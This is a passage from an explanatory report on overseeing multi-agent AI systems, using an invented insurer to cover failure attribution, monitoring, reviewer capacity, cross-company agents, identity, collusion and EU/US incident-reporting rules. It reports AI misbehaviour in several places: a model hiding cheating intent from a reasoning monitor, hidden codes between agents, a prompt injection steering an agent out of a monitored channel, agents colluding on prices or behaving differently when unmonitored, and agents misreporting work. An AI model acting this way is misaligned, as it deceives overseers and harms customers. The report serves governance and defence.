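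Later work has improved on both figures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same collection. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) kept the older GPT-4o but had it work backwards from the visible failure, mark where each error entered and which agent passed it on, look for agents stuck in a loop, and then judge which correction would have made the task succeed.

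| Method | Short runs: agent / step | Long runs: agent / step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29% / 19% | 12% / 4% |
| GPT-4o with Liao and colleagues' procedure | 67% / 50% | 74% / 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65% / 52% | 68% / 36% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 67% / 51% | 82% / 36% |

The two studies may not have used the same runs. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test of 63 short and 28 long runs, so a single long run would change a result for long runs by almost four points. The improvement since 2025 is still clear, but the best of these methods identifies the wrong step in about half of the short runs and almost two-thirds of the long ones.

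These scores could understate what the models can do, because Who&When lacks the agents' inputs and accepts only one answer where experts might defend several. They could also overstate how well a method works. In Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service tests, a rule that always blamed the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because when an agent gave up, the step labelled as the error was usually at the end. An organisation buying an attribution tool should ask how much more accurate it is than this rule.

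Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain more information about the failing step than they give in their answers. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. It picked the right step 48% of the time on short runs, compared with at most 14% when they asked the model directly. This might lead to better tools, but an insurer that rents its model over the internet usually cannot inspect that activity.

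For now, an AI investigator is most useful for drawing up a shortlist of possible causes for a person to test. The invented insurer could rerun a failed claim from the suspected handoff 20 times with the date corrected and 20 times with it unchanged. If the payment was right in 19 of the corrected runs and 3 of the unchanged ones, the date was very probably a cause. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, letting the AI investigator rerun systems in this way raised its accuracy at identifying the step from 30% to 33%, so replay helps, but judgement is still needed.

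### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal an assumption or a plan that the final message omits. Reid and colleagues call it one of the best tools available for understanding an agent's decisions, because the model uses the text to work towards its answer and cannot succeed at some tasks without writing certain things down. However, the text may not match the strategy the model follows.

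In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. A supervisor who only searched the reasoning for admissions could have concluded that the model's behaviour had improved.

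An agent's written reasoning is therefore stronger evidence when it admits a problem than when it mentions none. If the hypothetical insurer's payment agent writes "no approval found, but the customer is angry, so I will pay", staff have good reason to investigate. If it writes "approval on file", that does not prove an approval exists, so staff should look for it in the claims system. If it writes nothing about approvals, they cannot conclude that it checked. The record should keep the agent's reasoning separate from actions that software has confirmed, and note whether the vendor supplied the full reasoning or a summary.

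Developers can therefore make the evidence worse by rewarding agents for reasoning that looks clean, and Baker and colleagues advise against putting strong training pressure on that reasoning. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping both the agents' messages and the scores from safety monitors out of any training signal, so that training does not favour concealment. They also suggest having software paraphrase messages between agents, which blocks many but not all hidden codes. A paraphrase can lose a detail the receiver needs, so the insurer would have to log both the original and the paraphrase.

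Reasoning has another weakness when several agents are involved, because no single text contains the whole decision. The assessment agent's reasoning may explain why the damage is worth €4,000, and the payment agent's why it paid that amount, but neither discusses the wrong date in the intake note. Reid and colleagues suggest testing whether people can follow such a chain. Staff receive the records of finished cases, reconstruct what happened and why, and say where somebody could have intervened. The organisation measures how accurate they are, how long they take and which handoffs they miss. If two experienced employees at the insurer cannot explain an ordinary claim within an hour, they are unlikely to be able to explain a disputed one.

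### Interaction graphs and alerts

A record helps after a failure, but to intervene earlier, supervisors need a current view of the agents. An interaction graph, for example, shows each agent as a point and each exchange as an arrow. The insurer can compare this graph with the map from its risk assessment. If a new arrow appears from the payment agent to the fraud agent, somebody should find out which file connects them. If an existing arrow suddenly thickens, two agents may be sending the same claim back and forth.

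Fixed rules can raise many alerts with little effort, for example when a payment has no recorded approval or when two claims share a bank account but not a name. Gradual change is harder to catch because each action may be permitted on its own. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes software that compares an agent's recent actions with its earlier pattern and looks for suspicious sequences. In the paper's example, one transfer of $4,800 is normal, but five in a row to the same destination suggest an attempt to stay under a reporting limit. The software can automatically tighten an agent's limits but never loosen them, and it stops the agent as a last resort.

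Marín and Chaudhary have not yet tested the system on real agents. They cite a simulation of 847 workflows in which performance typically began to decline after 73 interactions. The invented insurer's agents would reach that number in less than 20 minutes if their 6,000 daily handoffs were spread evenly over 24 hours. The simulation may not resemble claims handling, but a weekly report would be too slow if drift began that early.

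Many companies instead ask a language model whether each task succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif tried this on their customer-service runs, and the model labelled 99% of them failures. When they ranked the runs by the probability the model gave for its verdict, failed runs came above successful ones only 43% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Ranking by the number of steps the agent took put failed runs higher 72% of the time, and ranking by how far the agent's internal activity differed from that in successful runs did so 79% of the time. These results come from one judge and one set of tasks, but they show that a company should compare an AI judge with a simple measure such as a step count before relying on it.

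Monitors also raise many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 20 of the insurer's 2,000 daily claims are wrong, and an alert catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 4% of the rest. Staff would receive 16 real warnings and about 79 false ones a day. Naagarajan and Streif therefore suggest using such monitors to decide which runs people should review first, not to replace their review.

### How much people can review

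Suppose the agents and alerts together escalate 100 claims a day, and a proper check takes six minutes. Checking them all takes ten hours. One employee working on them for a full eight hours can finish 80, so the backlog reaches 100 claims after a five-day week. To clear all 100 each day, the employee could spend only 4.8 minutes on each. The insurer's risk register already requires a random recheck of 100 claims a day, which could take another ten hours.

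Reid and colleagues advise setting a maximum load for each reviewer and measuring how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on each, how many they approve per hour and how often they overrule the agents. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause less important ones or add staff. It can also let software decide cases that are harmless and easy to reverse. The insurer might let an agent ask a customer for a missing photograph without human approval, but still have a person check every large payment.

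Reviewers can be overloaded even when their queue is short, because people who approve hundreds of correct proposals begin to trust the next one or approve it by reflex. They may also lose the skill to judge claims themselves. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people to make without the agents, which keeps their knowledge fresh.

Seeded errors show whether reviewers are still paying attention. The invented insurer could secretly plant five wrong claims a day among the escalated ones for ten days, and remove them before paying any of them. If the reviewers caught 35 of the 50, their measured detection rate would be 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could reasonably lie between about 56% and 81%. With 200 seeded errors and the same measured rate, the range would narrow to between 63% and 76%.

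Using the earlier figures, the alert misses four of the 20 wrong claims a day. Reviewers who catch between 56% and 81% of the other 16 would miss roughly three to seven more, so seven to 11 wrong claims would go undetected each day. A manager who knew only that a person reviews every alert might have expected almost no wrong claims to go undetected.

Reid and colleagues recommend comparing what reviewers catch when they have enough time with what they catch under their normal load. If the insurer's staff found 45 of 50 comparable errors in a quiet room but 35 in an ordinary week, workload would be a likelier explanation than lack of skill. The seeded errors have to resemble real mistakes, and because they cover only mistakes that somebody already knows about, a good result is weak evidence that reviewers would catch a new kind of failure.

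### Who may stop the system

Supervision is of little use if reviewers can only approve or reject single claims. Reid and colleagues list the powers reviewers need: to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to a tool, undo actions that have not yet taken effect, and hand the work over to people. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must have authority and support as well as competence. IAPP points out that an organisational chart does not prove that they do. It looks for a named reviewer, what that person may decide, what should trigger an intervention, whom to contact next, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

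It can easily be left unclear who has authority over a group of agents. At the invented insurer, the heads of customer service, claims, fraud prevention and finance are each responsible for one of the four agents. If a supervisor notices at night that payments are going to a wrong account, reaching all four heads could take hours, and the agents settle about 83 claims an hour. The insurer should allow one supervisor on duty to stop the whole system without asking anyone, and require the department heads to agree before it restarts.

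A complete stop would delay help for customers with burst pipes, so the supervisor should also be able to block payments while the intake agent continues to receive claims. Holding payments for a day gives the supervisor time to cancel them, since money that has left the bank may not come back. The insurer currently holds only payments above €1,000, so a fault could send thousands of smaller ones before anyone stopped the agents. The insurer could hold all payments for an hour, or limit the total that the agents may send in that time.

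Staff should practise stopping the agents on the live system at a quiet hour. They can start a few test claims, give the order to stop, and check the interaction record to see when each agent last acted. If an agent acted after the order was given, the order did not reach it.

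## Agents that belong to different organisations

The hypothetical insurer can inspect, change and stop its own four agents, but not an agent that belongs to another company. Suppose the insurer lets its assessment agent arrange roof repairs. The agent sends a description of the damage to a repair firm's agent, which replies with a price and a date, and the two negotiate until they agree.

The insurer sees only the messages it receives. It doesn't know which model the repair firm uses, what the firm told its agent (perhaps "never accept less than €900"), or what that agent has stored from earlier negotiations. The repair firm knows equally little about the insurer's agent. If the insurer switches off its agent halfway through, the repair firm's agent may still order tiles and pass the job to a subcontractor's agent.

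Companies already use AI agents on one side of some negotiations. Reid and colleagues report that Pactum's agents negotiate for Walmart within set limits, while people still negotiate for its suppliers. The researchers expect both sides to use agents before long.

### What gets harder at the boundary

Two companies can use the same word differently. An insurer's agent might mark a job "authorised" to say that the policy covers the damage, and a repair firm's agent might take this as an order to start work. A structured form does not prevent this misunderstanding if the two companies interpret the same field differently.

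Mistakes are also harder to reverse. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent starts negotiating for server hardware with a limit of $20,000. Days later, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes the deal above the corrected figure. Inside one company, staff could cancel the order, but here the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. An agent should therefore check its authority again immediately before it commits to anything.

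The other organisation's agent may also have different goals. A repair firm's agent could report an unfinished job as finished, or behave well on 50 small jobs and cheat on a large one. It could also learn that the insurer's agent always accepts the third offer. An agent with the goal of getting a good price can develop such tactics without instructions from the firm.

The other agent could also move the conversation elsewhere, for example with a link to "our faster booking system". If the insurer's agent follows the link, it leaves the channel that the insurer monitors. Zenity Labs, a security company, showed that this can happen by using hidden instructions to make an OpenClaw agent open a new chat connection and obey an attacker's messages. Attempts to plant instructions for other agents are common in public settings. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social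 platform for AI agents. The count includes 60 copies of one post and does not measure how often such attacks succeed.

### What the companies can arrange beforehand

If the insurer and the repair firm accept common rules, their agents operate under federated governance. The two companies can write the rules into a contract, or the operator of a repair marketplace can impose them on everyone who joins.

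| Arrangement | Who can put it in place | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation rules | The two companies or a marketplace operator | Ordinary contract practice, with little settled wording for agents |
| Terms on logging and notice | The two companies | Usable now, without a standard template |
| Verifiable agent identity | Payment networks, platforms, agent vendors, standards bodies | In use for some card payments; no general scheme |
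| Shared record | A marketplace operator, or the companies jointly | The techniques exist, but companies must assemble them |
| Joint sandbox | A marketplace operator or industry body | Research and early projects |
| Suspension of a participant | A marketplace operator; each company for its own agents only | Blocking an account is easy; good automatic triggers are not |

Participation rules should define important words such as "authorised" and "complete", describe acceptable conduct, name an arbitrator and set a cancellation period. Signing the rules binds the company, but its agent does the negotiating and has no access to the rules unless someone puts them in its instructions. Each company should therefore test whether its agent follows them.

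The contract could require both sides to keep messages and approvals for two years and to hand over the records of a disputed job within five working days. It could also require each side to give ten days' warning before changing its agent's model or tools. These periods are invented examples. The contract should also require the repair firm to get access to any logs that its software vendor holds. Nugteren recommends that the EU's AI Office and its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publish templates that buyers could use.

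A shared record joins the two companies' logs. Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign the entries for its own agents with a cryptographic mark that only it can produce and anyone can verify. Suppose the insurer's signed entry shows its agent accepting €1,020, while the repair firm's shows the same agent accepting €1,200. Neither company can change its entry later, and an investigator knows which message to examine, though the signatures do not show which amount is correct.

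In a joint sandbox, both companies run their agents together before any real money is at stake. Nugteren cites an experiment that shows why testing each agent separately is not enough. Two older models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when researchers combined them, compared with under 3% when each worked alone. The experiment studied deliberate misuse, with an attacker dividing the work between the models, so it does not suggest that the agents of ordinary business partners would fail as often.

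Suspension works best when someone operates the platform where the agents interact. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate channels for agents. A marketplace could then close the agents' channel during an attack while people continued to book repairs through the website. An operator can also see patterns that no participant sees. After a storm, for example, every insurer's agent might choose the cheapest repair firm, then switch to the next firm when the first firm's agent raises its price. Reid and colleagues suggest compulsory delays and automatic pauses for such cases, and advise keeping some triggers secret so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them.

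Without an operator, each company can stop only its own agents. The contract could also say that a stop notice cancels every offer a person has not yet confirmed. The repair firm's agent might keep working after such a notice, but the insurer would not owe money for that work.

### Verifying whose agent it is

Most of these arrangements depend on knowing whose agent one is dealing with. Suspending a dishonest agent from a marketplace achieves little if it can return under a new name.

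Chan and colleagues use "agent infrastructure" for the technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how they deal with others. They compare it with traffic lights and speed cameras, whereas training an agent to behave well is more like a driving course. Three parts of this infrastructure concern identity:

- Identity binding links an agent, or one of its actions, to a person or company. Somebody first verifies who the person or company is and then attaches that identity to the agent.
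- An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent. It can also connect helper agents to the agent that started them.
- A certificate makes a claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without approval.

The repair firm's agent could present an ID linked to the firm's company registration, along with a certificate showing that the agent may accept jobs worth up to €5,000. A trusted intermediary could keep the firm's identity private and release it only in a dispute, as internet providers release customers' details in criminal investigations.

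Certificates can create false confidence. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it, presumably because dubious sites had more reason to seek one. The insurer should therefore find out what a certifier examined, and when, before its agent relies on a certificate. Attackers can also steal IDs or use them to single out valuable targets.

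IDs are also of little use until many others recognise them. Chan and colleagues contrast them with tools for reviewing and undoing an agent's actions, which help a company even if nobody else has them. A company with a small budget might reasonably start with those tools.

Card payments are ahead of other uses in identifying agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay started in Australia in January 2026, and Reid and colleagues report that it lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. It identifies the agent only for one transaction on one network, so the insurer could not use it to find out who instructed a repair firm's agent during a week of negotiation.

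*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an agent that never registered anywhere. An investigator places a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the vendor that runs the agent searches its own systems for that text. Simple word-based canaries were almost always detectable when nobody tried to evade them. For hostile agents, the researchers hide the signal in the meaning of the text so that it survives paraphrasing. An agent that filters out this signal does its own task worse. The method needs the vendor's cooperation, so it could not trace an agent run on a private computer.

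In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on common standards for AI agents in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives the aim as agents that act securely for their users and work with one another. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes an industry-led approach, in which the agency hosts technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards. According to Forkast's *agent governance*, another NIST centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation in the same month. The concept paper treats each agent as an identity that is separate from human users and that a company has to manage from creation to removal.

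As of mid-2026, Forkast listed NIST's security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems as still in development. A concept paper invites comment on an approach but sets no requirements for companies to meet. The insurer can use the paper to decide what to ask a vendor, but cannot yet demand "a NIST-compliant agent identity" in a contract. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature.

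### How agents can keep prices high without an agreement

Reid and colleagues distinguish three forms of collusion between agents. In explicit collusion, agents openly discuss their strategy. In covert collusion, they hide signals in their wording or in the size or timing of a bid. In tacit collusion, they exchange no signals and only respond to each other's prices.

In an invented example of the tacit form, two repair firms compete for ten standard jobs a week from the insurer. Each job costs the firm that does it €600. The insurer chooses the cheaper firm and splits the work evenly when the prices are equal. Both firms charge €1,000, so each earns 5 × €400 = €2,000 a week. One firm's agent considers charging €990.

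| | Rival matches after a week | Rival matches after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit before the rival matches | €1,900 | €47.50 |
| Lost profit per week afterwards | €50 | €50 |
| Time until the cut has cost more than it gained | 38 weeks | Less than a week |

If the rival takes a week to respond to a price cut, the first firm wins all ten jobs that week, so it has a good reason to cut its price. If the rival's agent responds within an hour in a 40-hour week, the first firm gains only about an eighth of a job, and then both firms earn less. A fast response also reduces the risk of raising prices. An agent that raises its price to €1,010 loses about €50 if its rival follows an hour later, and then earns €50 more each week. Two agents that try small price changes and keep the profitable ones could end up charging well above the competitive price without exchanging messages or being told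 to collude. This example assumes that the rival always follows. If it often didn't, raising the price would be expensive.

The experiments support parts of this account. The newest is a 2026 pricing simulation by Huang and colleagues. Its agents could message one another, so the high prices in some runs are weak evidence of tacit collusion. Reid and colleagues cite other simulations in which agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level. They also cite Buscemi and colleagues, who found that pairs of GPT-4o agents playing repeated games developed signalling strategies of a kind that covert collusion would need. The agents could develop these strategies without fixing prices, so this result is evidence of only one component of collusion.

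The best evidence from a real market is still the German petrol study, where the pricing programs had no way to communicate. Reid and colleagues put the rise in margins at roughly 36% in markets with two or three stations, while Hammond and colleagues give 28% for markets with two. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Language-model agents could be better than those simpler programs at raising margins this way, or less likely to do so if they are instructed to compete.

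### What a competition authority would need

EU competition law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between companies, but a company may adapt to the prices it sees its rivals charging. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the Court of Justice held that parallel prices do not prove a concerted practice unless coordination is the only plausible explanation. American law requires an agreement, which courts can infer from circumstantial evidence, but not from parallel prices alone. If two agents reached €1,000 only by watching each other's prices, an authority might have no offence to prosecute, even if it could explain exactly how the agents arrived at that price.

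The authority would first have to rule out innocent causes. Suppose the price of a roof repair in the invented town rose from €800 to €1,000 after both firms adopted pricing agents, and more expensive tiles account for €60 of the increase. A shortage of roofers might explain the other €140. Comparing prices with those in a similar town where people still set them would help separate the agents' effect from other causes.

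Next, the authority would need the time of every price change, to see whether one agent regularly followed the other. It would also need the instructions each firm gave its agent, since "win as many profitable jobs as possible" and "avoid price wars" describe different intentions. It could check the agents' written reasoning for sentences such as "the other firm will match, so a cut is pointless". It could also rerun an agent against a simulated rival whose price never changes. If the agent then undercut the rival, its high price in the real market probably depended on how it expected the other firm's agent to respond.

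Evidence about what people knew and did may matter most in law. If both firms bought the same pricing service knowing that it would coordinate their prices, or told each other how their agents would respond, the authority would have evidence of something much closer to an agreement. A manager who ignored an alert about matching prices would at least have trouble claiming not to have known about them.

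The firms have little reason to collect this evidence, because they profit from the high prices their customers pay. Reid and colleagues therefore want marketplaces themselves to watch for synchronised price changes and to make monitoring a condition of participation. They also suggest running the same agent several times, telling it in some runs that it is monitored and in others that it is not. An agent that prices differently when told it is unmonitored needs closer examination. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adds that platforms can require documentation of an agent's objectives, training data and capabilities. If companies run openly available models, platforms can also ask them for the system prompts and details of any further training.

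In this market the insurer is a potential victim. It can keep a timestamped record of every quote, including those it rejected, and regularly request a few quotes from firms where a person sets the price. If the difference between the two groups of quotes grew, the insurer would have reason to ask questions and, if the answers were poor, to go to the authority.

### Three proposals for closing the gap

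Several organisations have proposed ways to govern agents that no single company controls. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, wrote a memo after a workshop with Brookings, the American research institute. The foundation's *New Memo* summarises the memo's five areas for action: identify, evaluate, monitor, report and incentivise. Nugteren's brief for Mila, a research institute in Quebec, covers many of the same areas for the EU and names an institution to lead each measure.

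| Area in the memo | What it would mean for roof repairs | Whom Nugteren would put in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | The repair firm's agent carries a standard ID | European standards bodies |
| Evaluate | Both agents go through a shared sandbox | European Commission |
| Monitor | Software watches the exchange and can halt it | No one for live monitoring; standards bodies for common logging rules |
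| Report | Either firm reports a dangerous near miss | European Commission and AI Office |
| Incentivise | Liability, insurance and purchasing rules reward careful firms | AI Office and ENISA, for purchasing guidance only |

The memo is broader, and its use of liability and insurance could reach companies that no AI law covers. Its weakness is that it does not settle who should carry out each action. About 40 experts took part in the workshop, but *When AI Agents Meet* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026), the announcement of a follow-up seminar in September, still listed this question as a matter for discussion. The foundation's staff had argued for similar measures a year earlier in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025). It compared agents with cargo ships, which broadcast their identity and position to everyone nearby. The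 comparison works better for identity than for conduct, because an agent's instructions are not visible in the way a ship's course is.

Nugteren assigns duties according to what each party can see. A model's developer would document what it knows about the model's behaviour with other agents, including under competitive pressure, and state where it has done no multi-agent testing. The companies that build and use the system see the real setting, so they would be mainly responsible for testing there. The insurer could apply this today by asking its vendor, "Have you tested this model in negotiations with another company's agent?" If the vendor answers "no" in writing, the insurer knows that it must do the test itself.

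Dividing the work according to what each organisation can see is fair, but it leaves a gap where no organisation sees enough. Neither the insurer nor the repair firm can observe the whole negotiation. Article 72(2) of the AI Act, which requires providers to analyse interaction with other AI systems, has the same limit because each provider analyses only what its own system encounters. Nugteren also points out that the Commission's one-system rule covers linked agents that serve a single high-risk purpose, but not separately controlled agents that cause harm together without sharing such a purpose. Nugteren proposes adding some agents to the high-risk list based on their autonomy and the tools they can access. This would bring more companies under the Act, but it would not let any of them observe the other side of an interaction.

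Brookings returned to the subject in October 2026 with *Shaping global governance of AI agents* (Signé and Yee Amezaga), which considers how agents strain existing governance and what practical oversight should look like. Huxiu's *从管模型到管行为* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, describes its central questions as what a system did, why it was allowed to do so and who is responsible. The Brookings article recommends checking agents at several points while they run, with monitoring, escalation to people and redress for those harmed. It also points out that agents affect people who don't use them, such as a homeowner who has to live with a roof repair.

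Checks during operation suit this problem because the insurer can apply them to every offer its agent is about to accept, without access to the repair firm's systems. Huxiu's commentary objects that such checks depend on rules written in advance, and that an agent can stay within its permissions and still take a route nobody expected. The insurer would therefore want both Nugteren's division of testing duties before the agents start work and checks on offers once they do. The memo's incentives would matter most for repair firms that see no reason to cooperate.

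### Cost, secrecy and standards fixed too early

Small firms may be unable to afford all this. If a joint test costs €20,000, a repair firm that does 40 jobs a year for the insurer would pay €500 a job, while a national chain with 10,000 jobs would pay €2. Strict requirements could therefore drive out small competitors and leave only a few large firms, which can tacitly collude most easily. A marketplace can spread the cost by testing once for all its members. For small jobs, the insurer can drop the joint test and limit the amount at risk instead.

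Companies also have good reasons to keep their agents' instructions secret. If the repair firm learned that the insurer's agent would go up to €1,200, it would have no reason to quote €900. Some techniques let an agent prove a claim without revealing the details. For example, an agent can prove that it has enough money for a purchase without showing the account balance. Each company can keep its full logs and give them to a neutral investigator if there is a dispute. Rival repair firms should not see one another's logs, since a shared record of prices would make collusion easier. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data, which suggests that competitors can cooperate without sharing their records.

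Privacy is a stronger objection when the agent belongs to an individual. Chan and colleagues warn that linking agents to people reduces anonymity, which can endanger some users and discourage whistleblowers. The insurer has a good reason to know which company will repair a roof, but not to identify everyone whose agent asks a general question about its policies. Customers' data needs protection too, because the insurer cannot recall an address once the repair firm's agent has it. The insurer's agent could negotiate using only the postcode and a description of the damage, and release the full address after a person confirms the job.

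If standards bodies settle on a format before anyone has much experience, companies may be stuck with a poor one. If they wait, each large vendor may build its own identity system, and the insurer's agent may be unable to verify a repair firm that uses another vendor. Nugteren recommends running pilots before anything becomes a formal standard. In the meantime, companies can agree to record the facts they will need under any later standard, such as the agent, its principal, the time and the approval, and leave the technical format open.

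### What to document when the other side is hidden

An organisation that cannot examine the other agent can still document its own assumptions, the situations it tested and the limits it set. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) offers a possible starting point, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which turns company policy into a specific mandate for each deployment. According to Huxiu, the profile records what an agent can do separately from what it is allowed to do. For example, the insurer's assessment agent might be able to accept a €50,000 quote without being authorised to do so.

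The invented insurer could add a page like this for each type of outside agent:

| Item | Invented entry for repair firms' agents |
|---|---|
| Known | Firm's company registration; contract version 2; ID checked at the start of each session |
| Unknown | Model, instructions, memory, subcontractors' agents |
| Assumption 1 | "Complete" means that a person has inspected the roof; the contract defines it so |
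| Assumption 2 | The firm's agent may bluff about price and dates |
| Situations tested | 300 simulated negotiations: honest, mistaken, bluffing, silent, and honest until the last large job |
| Not tested | The firm's real agent; more than one firm negotiating at once |
| Limits on each job | €1,500 without a person; authority checked again before acceptance; 24 hours to cancel |
| Limits on the total | €10,000 a day for each firm |
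| Channels | The agreed booking system only; the agent opens no links |
| Review when | The firm announces a new model, a definition causes a dispute, or average quotes rise by 10% |

The limit on the total matters because small commitments add up. At €1,500 a job, an agent that booked 40 repairs in a day could commit €60,000 before anyone used the right to cancel. With the daily limit, the insurer could lose at most €10,000 a day to any one firm, however badly it had misjudged that firm's agent.

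The insurer should treat the simulated negotiations with caution. Reid and colleagues suggest using copies of an organisation's own agent as stand-ins, but accept that this is less valid than a joint test. Two copies of Model A would probably understand "authorised" in the same way, so the test could miss the misunderstanding the insurer should worry about. Using models from other vendors, with instructions written by someone who has worked for a repair firm, would make the test harder and more realistic.

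Each assumption needs a sign that would show it is wrong and a person to watch for that sign. If the repair firm reports 30 roofs as complete and inspectors find four of them unfinished, the insurer should stop treating "complete" as grounds for payment, even if it never learns whether the firm's agent lied, misread a message or copied a subcontractor's mistake.

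## Reporting and investigating incidents that involve many agents

When agents cause harm or behave unexpectedly, the organisation has to contain the problem without destroying the evidence of how it happened. It may also have only days to report the incident to an authority, often before anyone knows which agent was at fault.

Suppose a supervisor at the invented insurer notices one morning that 90 payments have gone to the same unknown bank account. The work then follows this order:

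1. Stop. The supervisor blocks payments and pauses the agents, including any helpers they started.
2. Preserve records. Staff copy the claims folder, the agents' memories and instructions, and the interaction record before anyone repairs anything.
3. Decide whether the event is reportable. The compliance officer checks the insurer's list of duties and writes down the answer with a reason, even if the answer is no.
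4. Notify. The insurer tells the bank, the customers, the model's vendor and any authority that must know.
5. Investigate. Staff trace where the account number entered the system and why no later agent questioned it.
6. Correct the risk assessment. The insurer adds the failure and any link it had not mapped, and repeats the relevant tests before the agents restart.

Some steps overlap, since the bank needs a call within minutes to recover the money. The first two steps can also conflict, because restarting an agent clears its context and a hasty repair may overwrite the file that misled it. Pausing an agent is therefore better than deleting it.

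To preserve evidence, Article 73 of the AI Act (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*) also requires providers of high-risk systems to inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of an incident's causes.

### What to report, and how fast

| Rule and who reports | What counts | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73: providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | National market surveillance authority where the incident happened; for some systems, the AI Office | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
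| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice: developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the Act, "without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days |
| SB 53: developers of the most advanced models | Harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control, or tampering with or theft of a model, that causes death or injury; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
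| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027: developers of the most advanced models | Safety incidents, on the pattern of California's law | New office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |

The Code's reporting deadlines depend on severity. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They then send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

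Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. It covers only high-risk systems, so it will have no practical effect until the postponed duties for those systems begin. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on the article by August 2025, and the Commission published a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

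A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It does not have to know which agent made the decisive mistake, and it may send an incomplete report first. Experts and AI tools often reach different conclusions about which step was decisive, so a provider that waited for a settled explanation could easily miss the deadline.

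The 15-day reporting period can also start before the provider learns of the incident, because Article 73 counts, where applicable, from when the deployer becomes aware of it. If the hypothetical insurer noticed a serious error in a purchased pricing system on 1 March and told the vendor on 10 March, the vendor might have only six days left to report it. The purchase contract should therefore require the insurer to notify the vendor within about a day.

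Under the 2026 amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model now generally reports incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Exceptions include some systems from financial institutions.

None of the four rules covers the 90 misdirected payments, because the home-insurance system is not high-risk and the insurer does not develop advanced models. Other laws may still apply. For example, if the payment references revealed customers' names to a stranger, EU data-protection law would normally give the insurer 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority.

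### One event, several reports

Suppose the insurer's health-pricing system receives medical histories from an agent that a chain of clinics bought from another vendor. When a doctor writes "suspected diabetes", the clinics' agent sends the code for diabetes and puts the word "suspected" in a comment field. The insurer's records agent reads only the code, so over a month 400 applicants receive quotes that are too high.

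| Who could report | To whom | What the report could contain |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer, as provider of the pricing system | National authority | 400 wrong prices, each correct for the code received |
| The clinics' vendor | Perhaps nobody, if its agent is not high-risk | Every code sent, with the doctor's comment attached |
| The model's developer | AI Office, if it considers the incident serious | The model sometimes ignores comment fields |
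| An applicant | National authority, as a complaint | A quote that rose after a visit to a clinic |

An official who read only one of these reports would not learn that the word "suspected" got lost between the two companies. According to Nugteren, this happens because information about models goes to the AI Office while information about systems mostly goes to national authorities, and because each provider can report only what its own logs contain.

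Some separate reports do eventually reach the same body, because national authorities must immediately notify the Commission, which includes the AI Office, of any serious incident. But they can pass on only what they received, and in this example the clinics' vendor may never have sent them anything.

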